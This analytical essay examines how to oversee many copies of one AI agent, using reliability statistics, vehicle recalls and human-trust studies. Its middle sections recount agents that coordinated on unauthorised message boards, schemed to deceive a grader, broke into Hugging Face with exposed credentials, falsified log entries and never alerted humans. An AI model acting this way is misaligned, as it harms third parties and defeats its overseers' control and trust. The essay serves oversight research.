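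*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) shows how much testing time can be saved by running many copies of a system at once. If a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, a single copy would take 1,141,550 years on average to fail, but with 10,000 copies the first failure would come after about 114 years. Butler and Finelli thought the method hopeless because the systems they had in mind were so expensive that testers could rarely afford more than ten. AI agents are much cheaper to copy. With a million copies, the wait would be just over a year, provided that the copies fail independently.

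However, pooling can hide a bad configuration. Suppose the thousand copies fail on 100 of their 100,000 tasks. If they are all equally reliable and fail independently, about 905 copies should have no failures, 90 should have one, and five should have two or more. If instead ten copies have ten failures each, those ten fail about 10% of the time and the rest hardly ever fail, so the average rate of 0.1% describes none of them. The overseer should look for something the ten have in common, such as a tool or a customer, and keep a separate record for copies that share it.

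Copying also allows experiments that can't be run on a person. An overseer can save an agent's state just before a decision, start a hundred copies from that point, and change only the amount of money at stake. An ordinary track record is weak evidence of how an agent behaves when it could gain a lot by cheating, and this experiment tests that directly. But it works only if the copies treat the test as real. Hu and colleagues cite evidence that some models behave well in standard evaluations and differently when they are monitored less.

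### What a million clean tasks prove

Suppose a thousand copies complete a million tasks in 30 days without a failure. If failures are independent, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 3 per million tasks.

Some conditions, such as a bad update or a corrupted shared file, could make every copy fail on the same day. For this kind of failure, each day counts as one observation, no matter how many tasks the fleet completes. Thirty days therefore give only 30 observations, and the upper bound on the chance of such a failure is 10% per day.

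The fleet does about 33,000 tasks a day. At 3 failures per million tasks, it would fail on about one task every ten days. If every task failed on one day in ten, it would fail on an average of 3,300 tasks a day. The clean month doesn't rule out either.

Adding copies does not help with the second danger. With 2,000 copies, the bound for independent failures would fall to 1.5 per million tasks, but the bound for bad days would still be 10%. Lowering it to 1% would take 300 clean days, and lowering it to 0.1% would take more than eight years. In both cases, the model and its conditions would have to stay the same throughout.

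Some cases fall in between. The table shows what the same record proves about several possible causes of failure, assuming the million tasks came from 50 customers.

| Possible cause of failure | Independent observations | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| A random slip on one task | 1,000,000 tasks | 3 per million tasks |
| A faulty setup in one copy | 1,000 copies | 0.3% of copies |
| A customer whose requests the agents can't handle | 50 customers | 6% of customers |
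| A condition that affects every copy on the same day | 30 days | 10% of days |
| A serious flaw in a new model version | 1 version | 95% of versions |

The rule of three doesn't work for a single observation, so the last figure comes from the exact formula it approximates, 1 − 0.05^(1/n). One good version is very weak evidence that the next will be good.

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion about individual programs. They assume that a program fails at a constant rate and that the observer starts out knowing nothing about that rate. After a period t₀ without failure, the chance of a further period t without failure is t₀/(t₀ + t). Thirty days without failure therefore imply only a 50% chance of another 30. For a 90% chance of another month without failure, the overseer would first need to see nine such months.

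An overseer who knows that similar fleets have run for years with hardly any bad days can reasonably be more confident than 50-50 odds. But most of that confidence then comes from the earlier knowledge. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, someone wants to show that a program will typically run for a million hours before failing, but can test it for only a thousand hours. The test supports this conclusion only if the person more or less believed it beforehand.

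Shared failures are also easy to miss in testing. Butler and Finelli imagine separately written programs that each fail about once in 100,000 hours. If their failures were independent, two would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. But suppose they fail together once in 10 million hours. A 100-year test would still have a 92% chance of showing no joint failure, and the testers might conclude that the programs were independent. Copies of one model share every flaw in its weights, so there is even less reason to assume their failures are independent.

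The same problem affects the records of driverless cars. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) calculates how much confidence an assessor can have in such a car when successive miles may not be independent tests. An excellent record across many units can also end suddenly. Littlewood and Strigini mention the Bell system's telephone switches in the United States, which reportedly had no more than three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage on 15 January 1990.

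### How alike are copies in practice?

Whether copies count as many observations or one depends partly on how similarly they behave. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests, 50 times each, with settings that allowed a lot of randomness. They turned each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compared the embeddings. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's 50 answers to a request was above 0.8. Randomly paired answers from the whole collection scored 0.1 to 0.2. Different models also gave similar answers, with average similarities from 0.71 to 0.82.

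These numbers make copies look more alike than they are, because any two answers to the same request share a topic and some vocabulary. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) found that between 20% and 32% of pairs that answered the same request with different ideas also scored above 0.8 for similarity. Pairs from the original study did so two to three times as often, so part of the measured similarity is real.

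Schaeffer and colleagues also found plenty of repetition. When they asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the 750 answers compared time to a river. But of their 12 topics, time had some of the least varied answers, and changing the prompt reliably made the answers more diverse.

Neither study measured mistakes, and two copies can phrase things alike without being wrong on the same questions. Chen found a correlation of 0.80 between errors in one model's repeated answers. That is better evidence for an overseer, and it also suggests that copies given the same question behave much alike.

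Copies of one model can behave very differently if their histories differ. In Vaid's study, seeing one instance of cheating accepted made agents far more likely to cheat. In Cahyono's, wiping the memories of colluding pairs ended their collusion. The weights stayed the same in both cases. Tools also matter, since Wang and Mannby's forgeries failed where agents could easily search for the truth.

Giving copies separate instructions is a less dependable way to keep them distinct, at least when they talk to each other. In *Echoing*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues studied more than 2,500 conversations between agents and found that agents sometimes abandoned their assigned roles and mirrored their partners, which tests of single agents could not have predicted.

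An overseer cannot assume that copies with the same weights will behave the same way, because the average failure rate may vary widely between configurations. The overseer also cannot assume that copies with different instructions will fail independently, because they share any flaw in the weights, and it may affect every copy that meets the conditions that trigger it.

### Can one copy check another?

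A second copy that only repeats the task will miss most of the first copy's mistakes. Suppose each copy is wrong on 10% of tasks and their errors have a correlation of 0.80. Both are then wrong on 8.2% of tasks, so the second copy correctly answers only 18% of the tasks the first got wrong. An equally accurate model from another developer would get about half of them right, given the correlations of 0.38 to 0.46 that Chen found between model families.

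A copy can be a more useful checker if it approaches the work differently, for example by running the code, looking up the original source, or starting without the memories that misled the first copy. In Cahyono's experiments, new agents rejected unverified work that their more experienced partners accepted. Repeated attempts also work well against random errors, as in the Towers of Hanoi experiment. Given Shekkizhar and colleagues' results, it is probably safer to show the checker the work and the evidence than to let it discuss them with the agent it is checking.

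None of this helps much when the cause of a failure lies in the weights. A copy that has learned the same false claim will accept it. A hostile document that manipulates the first agent may well manipulate a checker that reads it. And if a model would misbehave whenever it gained by doing so, a copy may have the same reason to overlook the misbehaviour. An overseer worried about intent needs a check that doesn't depend on the same model, such as an exact test, a different model or a person.

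### Certifying a design and recalling a fleet

Aviation regulators already treat identical machines as one unit when deciding whether to trust them. They certify a design, known as a type, and every aircraft of that type must conform to it. If they find a fault in the design, they can require repairs to every aircraft of that type or ground them all, as they did with the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019 after two crashes.

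This approach also accounts for fleet size. Littlewood and Strigini discuss a requirement that critical aircraft systems fail catastrophically less than once in a billion hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure. The same arithmetic applies to agents. An agent that does 100 tasks a day and fails once in a million tasks will fail about once in 27 years, but 10,000 copies of it will produce about one failure a day.

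Driverless cars are a closer comparison, because the fault is usually in software that every car runs. In a June 2026 recall report filed with NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, Waymo listed 3,871 vehicles and estimated that 100% of them had the defect. The recall covered cars whose software allowed them to drive on freeways without a driver, whether or not each car had made the mistake.

In November 2026, California's motor vehicle department barred all of Waymo's robotaxis from the state's freeways because of the conduct of four cars. According to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*, the department said that three had driven into closed construction zones and a fourth had tried to pass a police car that was slowing traffic. Days later, Waymo issued two recalls, which covered all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, as Rivers (2026) reports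 in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. Fewer than one car in 1,000 had caused the ban. Barring the whole fleet makes sense because the other cars would probably have done the same thing in the same place, though it would be absurd to treat human drivers this way.

A company can repair a whole fleet at once, but showing that the repair worked is harder. Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles in December 2025 because they had driven past stopped school buses, and Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls, Updates Software for Over 3000 Vehicles, US Regulator Says* (2025) reports that all of them had the new software by 17 November. A year later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* says that most of the reported incidents had happened after that date. A completed recall is therefore not evidence that the problem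 is solved. The new software may still have been better than the old, since the cars had driven for another year and people may have been watching them more closely. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a fix can introduce a new fault, and that only a long failure-free run afterwards can show that it hasn't.

The comparison with aircraft and cars fails in several ways. Hu and colleagues point out that changes to an airframe require new certification and leave physical traces, while an operator can change an agent's instructions in seconds without anyone noticing. Certifying a model's weights alone would be like certifying an aircraft without knowing which controls its owner will install. A car also has one main job, whereas the same model may write code at one company and approve payments at another, so its record at the first company is much less useful to the second.

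Recalls also require someone who can find every unit. Waymo owns all the vehicles in its recalls and knows what software each one runs. A developer that lets customers download a model's weights may not know who is running copies, and it cannot force them to stop.

The most important difference may be that an overseer gets less warning with agents than with cars. Cars meet closed lanes and school buses at different times, so the first few incidents can reveal a fault before most of the fleet meets the same situation. But someone who finds a message that defeats one agent can send it to every copy within minutes.

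## What did copies of one model do when they could communicate?

In two incidents in 2026, large numbers of AI agents that were supposed to be isolated found unauthorised ways to exchange messages. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing worked together to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. From May to early July, agents apparently built by OpenAI shared test answers on a German wiki. The Hugging Face incident is much better documented because outside investigators could read the agents' reasoning as well as their messages.

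### The Hugging Face incident

From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test in which an agent must use a particular flaw in a piece of software to retrieve a hidden string called a flag. METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, later sent three investigators. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model and about 5% on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

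Some of the tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the 898 tasks included 198 that none of its models had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other. On the evening of 8 July, an agent stuck on one of the 198 left a request for help in an internal system that the other agents could reach. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files.

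Within hours, the agents had found a shortcut to the flags. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that the grader would also check how they had obtained each flag. OpenAI's version had no such check, so they could have submitted the flags and passed. Instead, hundreds of agents spent days looking for ways to deceive the grader. On 10 July, one agent found Hugging Face login credentials exposed on the internet, and others hoped to learn from the company's systems how the grader worked. About 700 agents joined the attack, which reached production systems and some private data before Hugging Face locked them out on 13 July.

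The agents shared a mistaken belief about the grader and did not correct it in 70,000 messages. They did correct some other mistakes. When one agent predicted that many of their virtual computers were about to restart, others soon pointed out that this had not happened. The mistake about the grader was harder to discover, because an agent learned nothing about grading until it submitted its answer, and by then its run was over.

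### Approval from peers

Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One went ahead anyway, reasoning "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." OpenAI describes a case in which an agent first decided that it should not harm real infrastructure. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated the message as authorisation, although the sender had no authority to give it.

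Agents also sometimes treated silence as permission. One announced a risky step, said it would proceed unless somebody vetoed it, and waited about 40 seconds. Another reasoned that it could explore the access some newly obtained credentials gave, because nobody on the message board had told agents to hold off.

Agents could also restrain one another. One asked on the board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset for access. Another vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating people to get into a system), and the first agent obeyed. Wijk and colleagues think the agent that vetoed the email probably took part in the attack itself.

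The attack spread quickly. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined. This resembles Vaid's experiments, in which agents copied cheating that they saw others get away with, but the incident had no comparison group of agents doing the same tasks without a board. An AI classifier examined the reasoning of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour and found that 97 wanted information about the grader or access to it, 25 had an assignment from another agent or were dividing up work, and 21 wanted to help their peers. Most agents therefore seem to have had their own reason to attack, and their peers' conduct may mainly have helped them dismiss their own objections.

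### Roles and successors

Some agents became coordinators without anyone appointing them. About ten hours after the first message, a new agent arrived with the same task as the board's founder and a much larger computing budget. The founder gave it a file of notes and let it take over the research. The successor then divided the work into projects and assigned them to other agents. While it was active, it sent about 10% of all assignments on the board, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that traced back to it.

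The successor also appointed recruiters, which persuaded other agents to run experiments that would probably ruin their own tasks. The recruiters looked for agents that had little budget left or believed the grader would disqualify them anyway. Many volunteers reasoned that they had little to lose and that the results would help the other agents. One agreed despite having a very large budget left.

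Any agent could post under any name. After one accidentally impersonated another on 13 July, some began to sign their messages cryptographically. At least 19 agents published keys, and they sent 429 signed messages. The signatures could show that two messages came from the same agent, but not that the agent had any right to give orders. At least one agent followed a signed instruction without checking the signature.

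The shared message store outlasted the agents that wrote to it. The eleven main coordinators of the attack whom investigators identified had all stopped running by early on 12 July. A week later, according to OpenAI's technical report, agents running on a different unreleased model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access to an OpenAI system.

Clearing the store did not solve the problem either. Agents had built an earlier message board in May and June, which OpenAI accidentally erased when it rebuilt the affected system in early July. By 8 July, agents had created a new one. In Cahyono's experiments, by contrast, wiping both agents' memories always ended their collusion. The results probably differed because OpenAI had trained its research model while the first board existed. OpenAI found that training had reinforced the use of improvised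 channels, so new copies probably started with the habit already in their weights.

### Refusing and reporting

Some agents declined to take part in the attack. OpenAI quotes one that called it "clearly unethical" and another that decided "We should not." It also says that some agents took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data. OpenAI does not say how many refused, but of the 533 agents already on the board, at most 53 stayed out of the attack, and some of those may have been busy with other work. Wijk and colleagues found that ethical concerns rarely limited what agents did.

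No agent reported its concerns to a human. The investigators searched about 1,300 transcripts with an AI classifier and found only three to six agents that considered doing so. One reasoned that reporting exposed credentials was not its task. Others saw no easy way to reach a person and did not look for one. Some posted their concerns on the message board instead, as though it were the proper authority.

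If the 1,300 agents were independent, the chance that such an agent reports misconduct would be below about 0.23%, by the rule of three. But nearly all of them were copies of one model reading the same board, so the result is closer to a single observation. The result also doesn't show what they would have done with an obvious reporting channel. An overseer could test this by giving copies such a channel and staging misconduct for them to see.

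### What separate records would have shown

A track record for each agent would have given an overseer little warning, because each copy started with no history. A copy's result would often have been an unremarkable failure on a task that no model had ever solved. An agent that ruined its own run to help the others would have looked like one that had crashed.

Reading a few transcripts at random might not have helped either. If OpenAI launched 20,000 agents, the 1,200 on the board were 6% of them, and a reviewer who read 20 transcripts would have had a 29% chance of seeing none from those 1,200. With 100,000 agents, the chance would have been 79%.

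A record for the model version would have been more useful. OpenAI later reviewed one of the training runs that contributed to the research model. The overall rate of unauthorised communication had stayed roughly constant, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, had risen sharply. An overseer would have had to record how serious each case was to see the change.

The warnings that reached people at the time came mostly from shared systems.

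| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July outage did not know how significant this was |
| 27 June | A security tool detected agents scanning the internal network | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
| 4–5 July | Agents overloaded a shared system, and responders found that someone had gained administrator access | OpenAI rebuilt the system and resumed testing on 7 July |
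| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed a break-in | OpenAI asked whether the break-in had affected its own data |
| 19 July | A security tool detected unusual use of credentials | OpenAI stopped the test and connected it to the break-in the next day |

The alert of 27 June came two weeks before the attack. Responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run and learned that its agents were using an improvised message board and reaching other parts of the network. This was evidence of a problem involving many agents, not just one faulty run. OpenAI does not explain why the on-call staff thought the test could continue, but it says that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

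### The German wiki

Outsiders discovered the wiki incident and had only the messages to work from. Von Arx, Byrd, Kitts and Larsen published their findings in September 2026 as *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*. Willison (2026) summarises their timeline in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*. On 24 May, agents began posting lists of links on DSEWiki, a dormant German wiki for software developers. A human moderator noticed and cleaned up on 2 June. From 16 June, agents made about 13,000 edits in a week. When they noticed the moderator deleting pages, they made backup copies. Activity stopped on 22 June, apart from a last burst on 1 and 2 July. The agents' tasks seem to have had a time limit, and the agents left answers to help one another finish in time.

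Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports 18,000 messages under 3,700 names that the agents had given themselves. That is about five messages per name, but we can't tell from the names how many agents there were, because one agent could have used several names and several agents could have chosen the same one. Wijk and colleagues could match nearly every name to a transcript for the Hugging Face incident, but nobody outside OpenAI could do that for the wiki.

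Names are also weak evidence of who ran the agents. According to ICT Business' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub*, about half the names suggested a link to OpenAI, but anyone can call an agent "OpenAIResearcher". Better evidence comes from a Reuters report, quoted by Willison, in which two people familiar with the matter said that OpenAI officials had known of the incident for weeks.

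OpenAI objected to the word "hacking" and said it had not reviewed the researchers' report before publication, according to the AI Incident Database. A spokesperson also said that the German activity was unrelated to Hugging Face. OpenAI did not deny in either statement that the agents were its own. Four people told Reuters that some in the company, including legal advisers, had resisted attempts to widen the investigation. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged an investigation.

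Five days after the wiki story broke, Nolan (2026) reported on additional sites in *OpenAI’s rogue agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*. The activity on these sites does not necessarily represent 12 more independent incidents, since the same model or training run may have produced all of it.

It is still unclear how so many agents found the same obscure wiki. Willison suggests that training may have taught the model where to look. If so, later copies could have met there without first exchanging messages, and cutting the links between running agents would not have been enough to keep them apart.

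### An outlier or a pattern?

OpenAI attributes the Hugging Face incident to agents cheating to earn rewards, persisting with seemingly impossible tasks, communicating without permission, and adopting goals from other agents. In its technical report, it calls the incident "an outlier scenario" caused by a rare combination of events. The test ran without many of the safeguards that OpenAI uses in its products, and the company had trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents. Agents that did more reasoning were more likely to use the board.

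OpenAI reports that adding its usual product instructions and software can make a model over 100 times less likely to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym. It also says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Both results come from tests OpenAI ran after the event, when it knew what to look for, so they may not apply to a new kind of misconduct.

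Even a hundredfold improvement may not be enough for a large fleet. If each of 20,000 agents has a one-in-1,000 chance of starting a message board, about 20 will start one. If that chance falls by a factor of 100, there is still an 18% chance that at least one agent starts a board, which the others can then join.

The outside investigators agree that impossible tasks contributed, but their account of the agents' motives differs from OpenAI's. OpenAI describes looking up solutions online as a primary driver of the attack. Wijk and colleagues found that agents cared more about how to fool the grader. In their sample of 100 agents, this was the main motive for about 60%, while about 30% mainly wanted solutions or other agents' transcripts. The investigators say these motives were often hard to separate.

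Their evidence also suggests that the communication was less exceptional than the word "outlier" implies. Several OpenAI researchers told them that the models involved had tended to create unauthorised message boards since at least May, and they mention reports of similar boards among other companies' agents. The wiki is further evidence of this, especially if its agents were doing web research, as Willison believes, and not hacking. The rare combination of events may explain why the agents attacked another company, but it is a weaker explanation for why they began to communicate.

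The third difference is over whether the logs were falsified. OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Wijk and colleagues found falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts OpenAI gave them. Both statements could be true if the graders and monitors use logs different from those transcripts. All the falsified entries the investigators found were small tests, and in the cases they saw, the agents' stated aim was to fool the automated grader, not people. More extensive falsification would have been harder to detect.

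The investigators had only six days on OpenAI's premises. Nearly all their data came from 7 to 13 July. OpenAI supplied the data and could redact the report. At the end of their second visit, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, covering roughly 30% of the relevant activity. They learned of the successful falsification only on the third visit, when they had about 1,300 transcripts.

The investigators also relied on AI to read the transcripts, many of which were millions of tokens (pieces of words) long. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the incident. It overlooked a large amount of data for one chart, invented differences between two datasets, and described one agent's deceptive conduct too charitably. The investigators could not rule out that it had misled them on purpose. The totals for messages and for agents on the board come from fairly simple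 searches, so they are more reliable than the figures for motives, participation in the attack, and agents that considered telling a human.

The 90% participation rate in the attack is a poor estimate of how a commercial fleet would behave, because most of the agents ran on a model that OpenAI never meant to release, with reduced safeguards and on tasks that may have had no solution. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, which shows that a model on public sale can join an attack under such conditions. How often it would do so is unknown, because the investigators' figures do not include how many Sol agents never found the board.

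## Do human overseers judge groups of agents well?

When one of several agents fails, the person watching them has to decide whether to trust the others less. Psychologists studied this decision with gauges, drones and household devices long before companies deployed AI agents. They distinguish component-specific trust, in which people judge each automated aid by its own performance, from system-wide trust, in which people treat the aids as a unit, so one aid's errors change their trust in all of them.

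Most of this research treats system-wide trust as a bias, which is correct when the aids are unrelated. But if the aids are copies of one model, one failure is often a good reason to distrust the rest, so it is a mistake to judge each agent only by its own record.

### What people do when one aid fails

In the early 1990s, Lee and Moray had people run a simulated pasteurisation plant in which one of three subsystems sometimes failed. *Enhancing component-specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design* (Lopez, Watkins and Pak, 2022) recounts that participants' trust in one subsystem could change without affecting their trust in the others.

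Most later studies found the opposite. In *System-wide versus component-specific trust using multiple aids* (2009), Keller and Rice had participants fly a simulated drone while checking two gauges for faults. Each gauge had an automated aid that was right 100%, 85% or 75% of the time. An unreliable aid lowered participants' trust in a reliable one next to it. Keller and Rice's *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation* reports a closely related experiment with 36 people.

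Some spread of distrust might be expected with two gauges, because one bad aid is half of the system. *Using System-Wide Trust Theory to Reveal the Contagion Effects* (Geels-Blair, Rice and Schwark, 2013) therefore used eight gauges. One aid was right only 70% of the time and the other seven were always right, yet distrust still spread to the seven. It spread more when the bad aid raised false alarms than when it missed real faults. *Applying the Compliance-Reliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task* (Tunstall, Geels-Blair and Rice, 2013) reports that false alarms did more than misses to make participants less willing to act on the good aids' alarms and less willing to assume that all was well when those aids were silent.

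The effect also appears in tasks closer to supervising agents. In *Application of a System-Wide Trust Strategy when Supervising Multiple Autonomous Agents* (Walliser, de Visser and Shaw, 2016), participants supervised four simulated drones that classified targets as friendly or enemy. When one drone was inaccurate, participants checked the drones' answers more often, spent longer checking and made more mistakes themselves. They also rated the other three drones as less trustworthy, even though those three were always right.

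The main contrary result comes from experienced operators. *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics* (Dolan, 2024) describes a US Air Force study of 13 fighter pilots in a realistic cockpit simulator. Each pilot flew six missions with four drones, and in four of the missions one drone made an error. The pilots' trust in the other drones did not fall significantly. Their expertise could explain this, but a study of 13 people can easily miss a moderate effect. The error was also mild. The drone fell behind in formation and then corrected itself, according to Mator and Piper's *The contagion effect of trust in multi-UAV systems*, which describes the study's design.

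People also differ in how one agent affects their trust in another. Chung and Yang found that some people let their trust in one agent spread to the other, some judged each agent separately, and some rated an agent higher because the other agent was worse. Spreading was more common than this contrast effect, according to Purdue University's *New Paper on Individual Trust Bias Published in Human Factors* (2026).

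### When distrust should spread

Suppose an overseer thinks there is a 10% chance that an agent has a flaw that makes it fail on 30% of its tasks, and that an agent without the flaw fails on 1%. The expected failure rate is then 3.9%. If agent A fails on its first task, the chance that it is flawed rises to 77%, because a flawed agent is 30 times as likely to fail as a sound one. Its expected failure rate rises to 23%.

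What the overseer should now expect from agent B depends on what the two agents share.

| Relation between A and B | B's expected failure rate after A fails |
|---|---|
| Unrelated, so a flaw in one is no evidence about the other | 3.9% |
| Even odds that they share any such flaw | 13.6% |
| Copies that certainly share any such flaw | 23.3% |

A person with strict component-specific trust would stay at 3.9% in all three cases, and a person with complete system-wide trust would go to 23.3% in all three. Each would be right in only one case. Neither habit is well calibrated in general, because how far suspicion should spread depends on what caused the failure and which other agents that cause can affect. If A failed because of its weights, the overseer should suspect every agent with the same weights, but if A had the wrong password, the overseer should suspect only the agents that use the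 same password, whatever model they run on.

B's own record should matter too. Even in the last row, ten successes by B would bring its expected failure rate back down to 3.7%, provided that the flaw would have shown up on those tasks. This is the best reason for thinking that Walliser's participants made a mistake. They might reasonably have suspected at first that four similar drones had the same fault, but they had performance information, and three of the drones were always right. With AI agents, though, it is important to check that the tasks would have revealed the flaw. If A failed because a document contained hidden instructions, and B has never received such a document, B's ten successes are not evidence that it would handle one safely.

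Some of the survey evidence for system-wide trust is harder to call an error. Rice, Winter and colleagues (2016), in *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?*, asked 94 people to imagine a flight. People who read that the oxygen masks dropped by mistake gave lower trust ratings to the aircraft's automated devices, including the autopilot and landing gear, than people who read about an uneventful flight. A second survey of 120 people, about a rental car with a faulty fuel warning light, gave a similar result. The main statistical test in each survey averages over all five devices, including the broken one, so it cannot show how much trust people lost in the others. Although the devices are separate, the same company maintains them, so someone who finds one fault in a rental car has a little more reason to wonder about its brakes.

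The pilots' restraint could likewise be a mistake with real drones. Their missions used either one or two types of drone. If drones of one type ran the same software, an error in one would be a reason to watch the others of that type more closely. Dolan reports that the mix of types made no significant difference to the pilots' trust. This did no harm in the simulator, since the other drones worked, but with a real software fault the pilots might have lost the formation. OpenAI's on-call staff may have similarly underestimated a shared problem when they let the ExploitGym test continue after the alert of 27 June.

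AI agents that check other agents can also extend distrust from one component to others. In *Trust Between AI Agents*, some models responded to a failure by checking components that had never failed, which the paper compares to collective punishment. The paper had only ten runs for each failure condition. Whether such checking is wasteful depends on whether the components could have failed for the same reason.

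### How people supervise one AI agent

The best data on how people supervise AI agents cover one agent at a time, and they come from Anthropic, which sells agents. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people used the company's coding agent, Claude Code, from late 2025 to early 2026. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without approving any actions in about 20% of sessions, while people with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

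Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, but the increase doesn't prove that experienced users are more watchful, because someone who approves every action has little need to interrupt. Many interruptions had little to do with safety. The most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and the next was that the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much (17%). The people who reach 750 sessions may also have been more trusting from the start. The data don't show whether trust was calibrated, meaning whether users gave more freedom to agents that had earned it.

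People were less involved in harder tasks. When customers' agents acted through Anthropic's API, a person was involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% of actions on complex ones. Approving each step becomes impractical when a task has hundreds of steps.

Approving each step may not achieve much. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users accept 97% of permission requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so that figure alone does not show carelessness. But Anthropic also paid 1,053 testers to do coding work and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

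Anthropic used these results to justify replacing most requests with an automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The comparison has two weaknesses. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real user. The comparison also counts only dangerous commands, so a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Neither weakness explains why testers refused less often as they received more requests, which looks like habituation.

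People seem to examine larger decisions more closely. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code submits for approval, compared with 3% of individual requests. This suggests that reviewers think more carefully when asked a few substantial questions than when asked hundreds of small ones. Some rejections are surely matters of taste, though, so the figures do not measure how many errors people catch.

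### Following several agents at once

Nobody seems to have measured how many AI agents one person can supervise well. Vorwerck (2026), writing for Anthropic in *Running auto mode in production*, says that reviewing every command becomes the bottleneck when sessions run in parallel, but gives no number. The drone experiments each used four drones, so they cannot show how many are too many to supervise well.

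The time needed to check each agent's work limits how many agents one person can oversee. If an agent works for 45 minutes and its overseer then needs five minutes to check the result, one person can keep at most ten agents busy. The median turn in Claude Code lasts about 45 seconds, and if each turn needs a 15-second check, the limit is four agents. Both figures assume that the person never pauses and loses no time switching between agents. They also don't account for how well the person checks the work. Someone who checks ten agents one after another could approve the same mistake ten times without ever seeing two of the answers together.

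There is even less evidence on whether reviewers notice when agents agree for a bad reason. In the gauge and drone studies, one aid was visibly worse than the rest, but no agent stands out when they share an error. Even an attentive reviewer could spot a shared error only by knowing where each agent's answer came from.

Anthropic's experiment offers a hint about a related question, whether people catch what an automatic check misses. The testers refused only 6 (5%) of the 116 dangerous commands that the check let through, compared with 15% of those it blocked. They therefore did worse on the commands where an overseer most needs human review, probably because some commands are harder for anyone to recognise as dangerous. Adding the testers' refusals to the automatic check would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

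### Can displays or training help?

Researchers have tried several ways to make people judge each aid separately, with little success. Walliser and colleagues gave participants information about performance, which stopped them from trusting all four drones equally but did not stop distrust from spreading. Kluck and colleagues (2018) gave four drones different colours, sizes and wing shapes, and distrust still spread. In the pilot study, different type names and suggested capabilities had no significant effect, although there was no spread to prevent.

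Lopez and colleagues had 82 students control the lights in four rooms of a simulated house, either by hand or through voice assistants. Half of the students had one assistant for the whole house, and half had an assistant with its own name and voice for each room. After 12 rounds without faults, the living-room lights began to fail 40% of the time, while the lights in the other rooms kept working perfectly. The table shows average trust on a scale from 0 to 100 and how often students used the automation.

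| Assistants and room | Trust before | Trust after | Use before | Use after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One voice, living room | 47 | 21 | 35% | 28% |
| One voice, other rooms | 46 | 65 | 34% | 51% |
| Four voices, living room | 45 | 24 | 35% | 22% |
| Four voices, other rooms | 45 | 42 | 36% | 35% |

With separate voices, ratings for the good rooms barely moved, so Lopez and colleagues conclude that separate voices produced component-specific trust. But with one voice, trust in the good rooms rose, whereas spreading distrust would have lowered it. Those rooms worked every time, so a rating of 65 is arguably better calibrated than 42, a possibility the paper acknowledges. The number of voices had no statistically significant effect on how students used the automation.

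Giving copies of one model different names and voices could do harm, because it would encourage an overseer to treat the agents as unrelated when they share every flaw in their weights.

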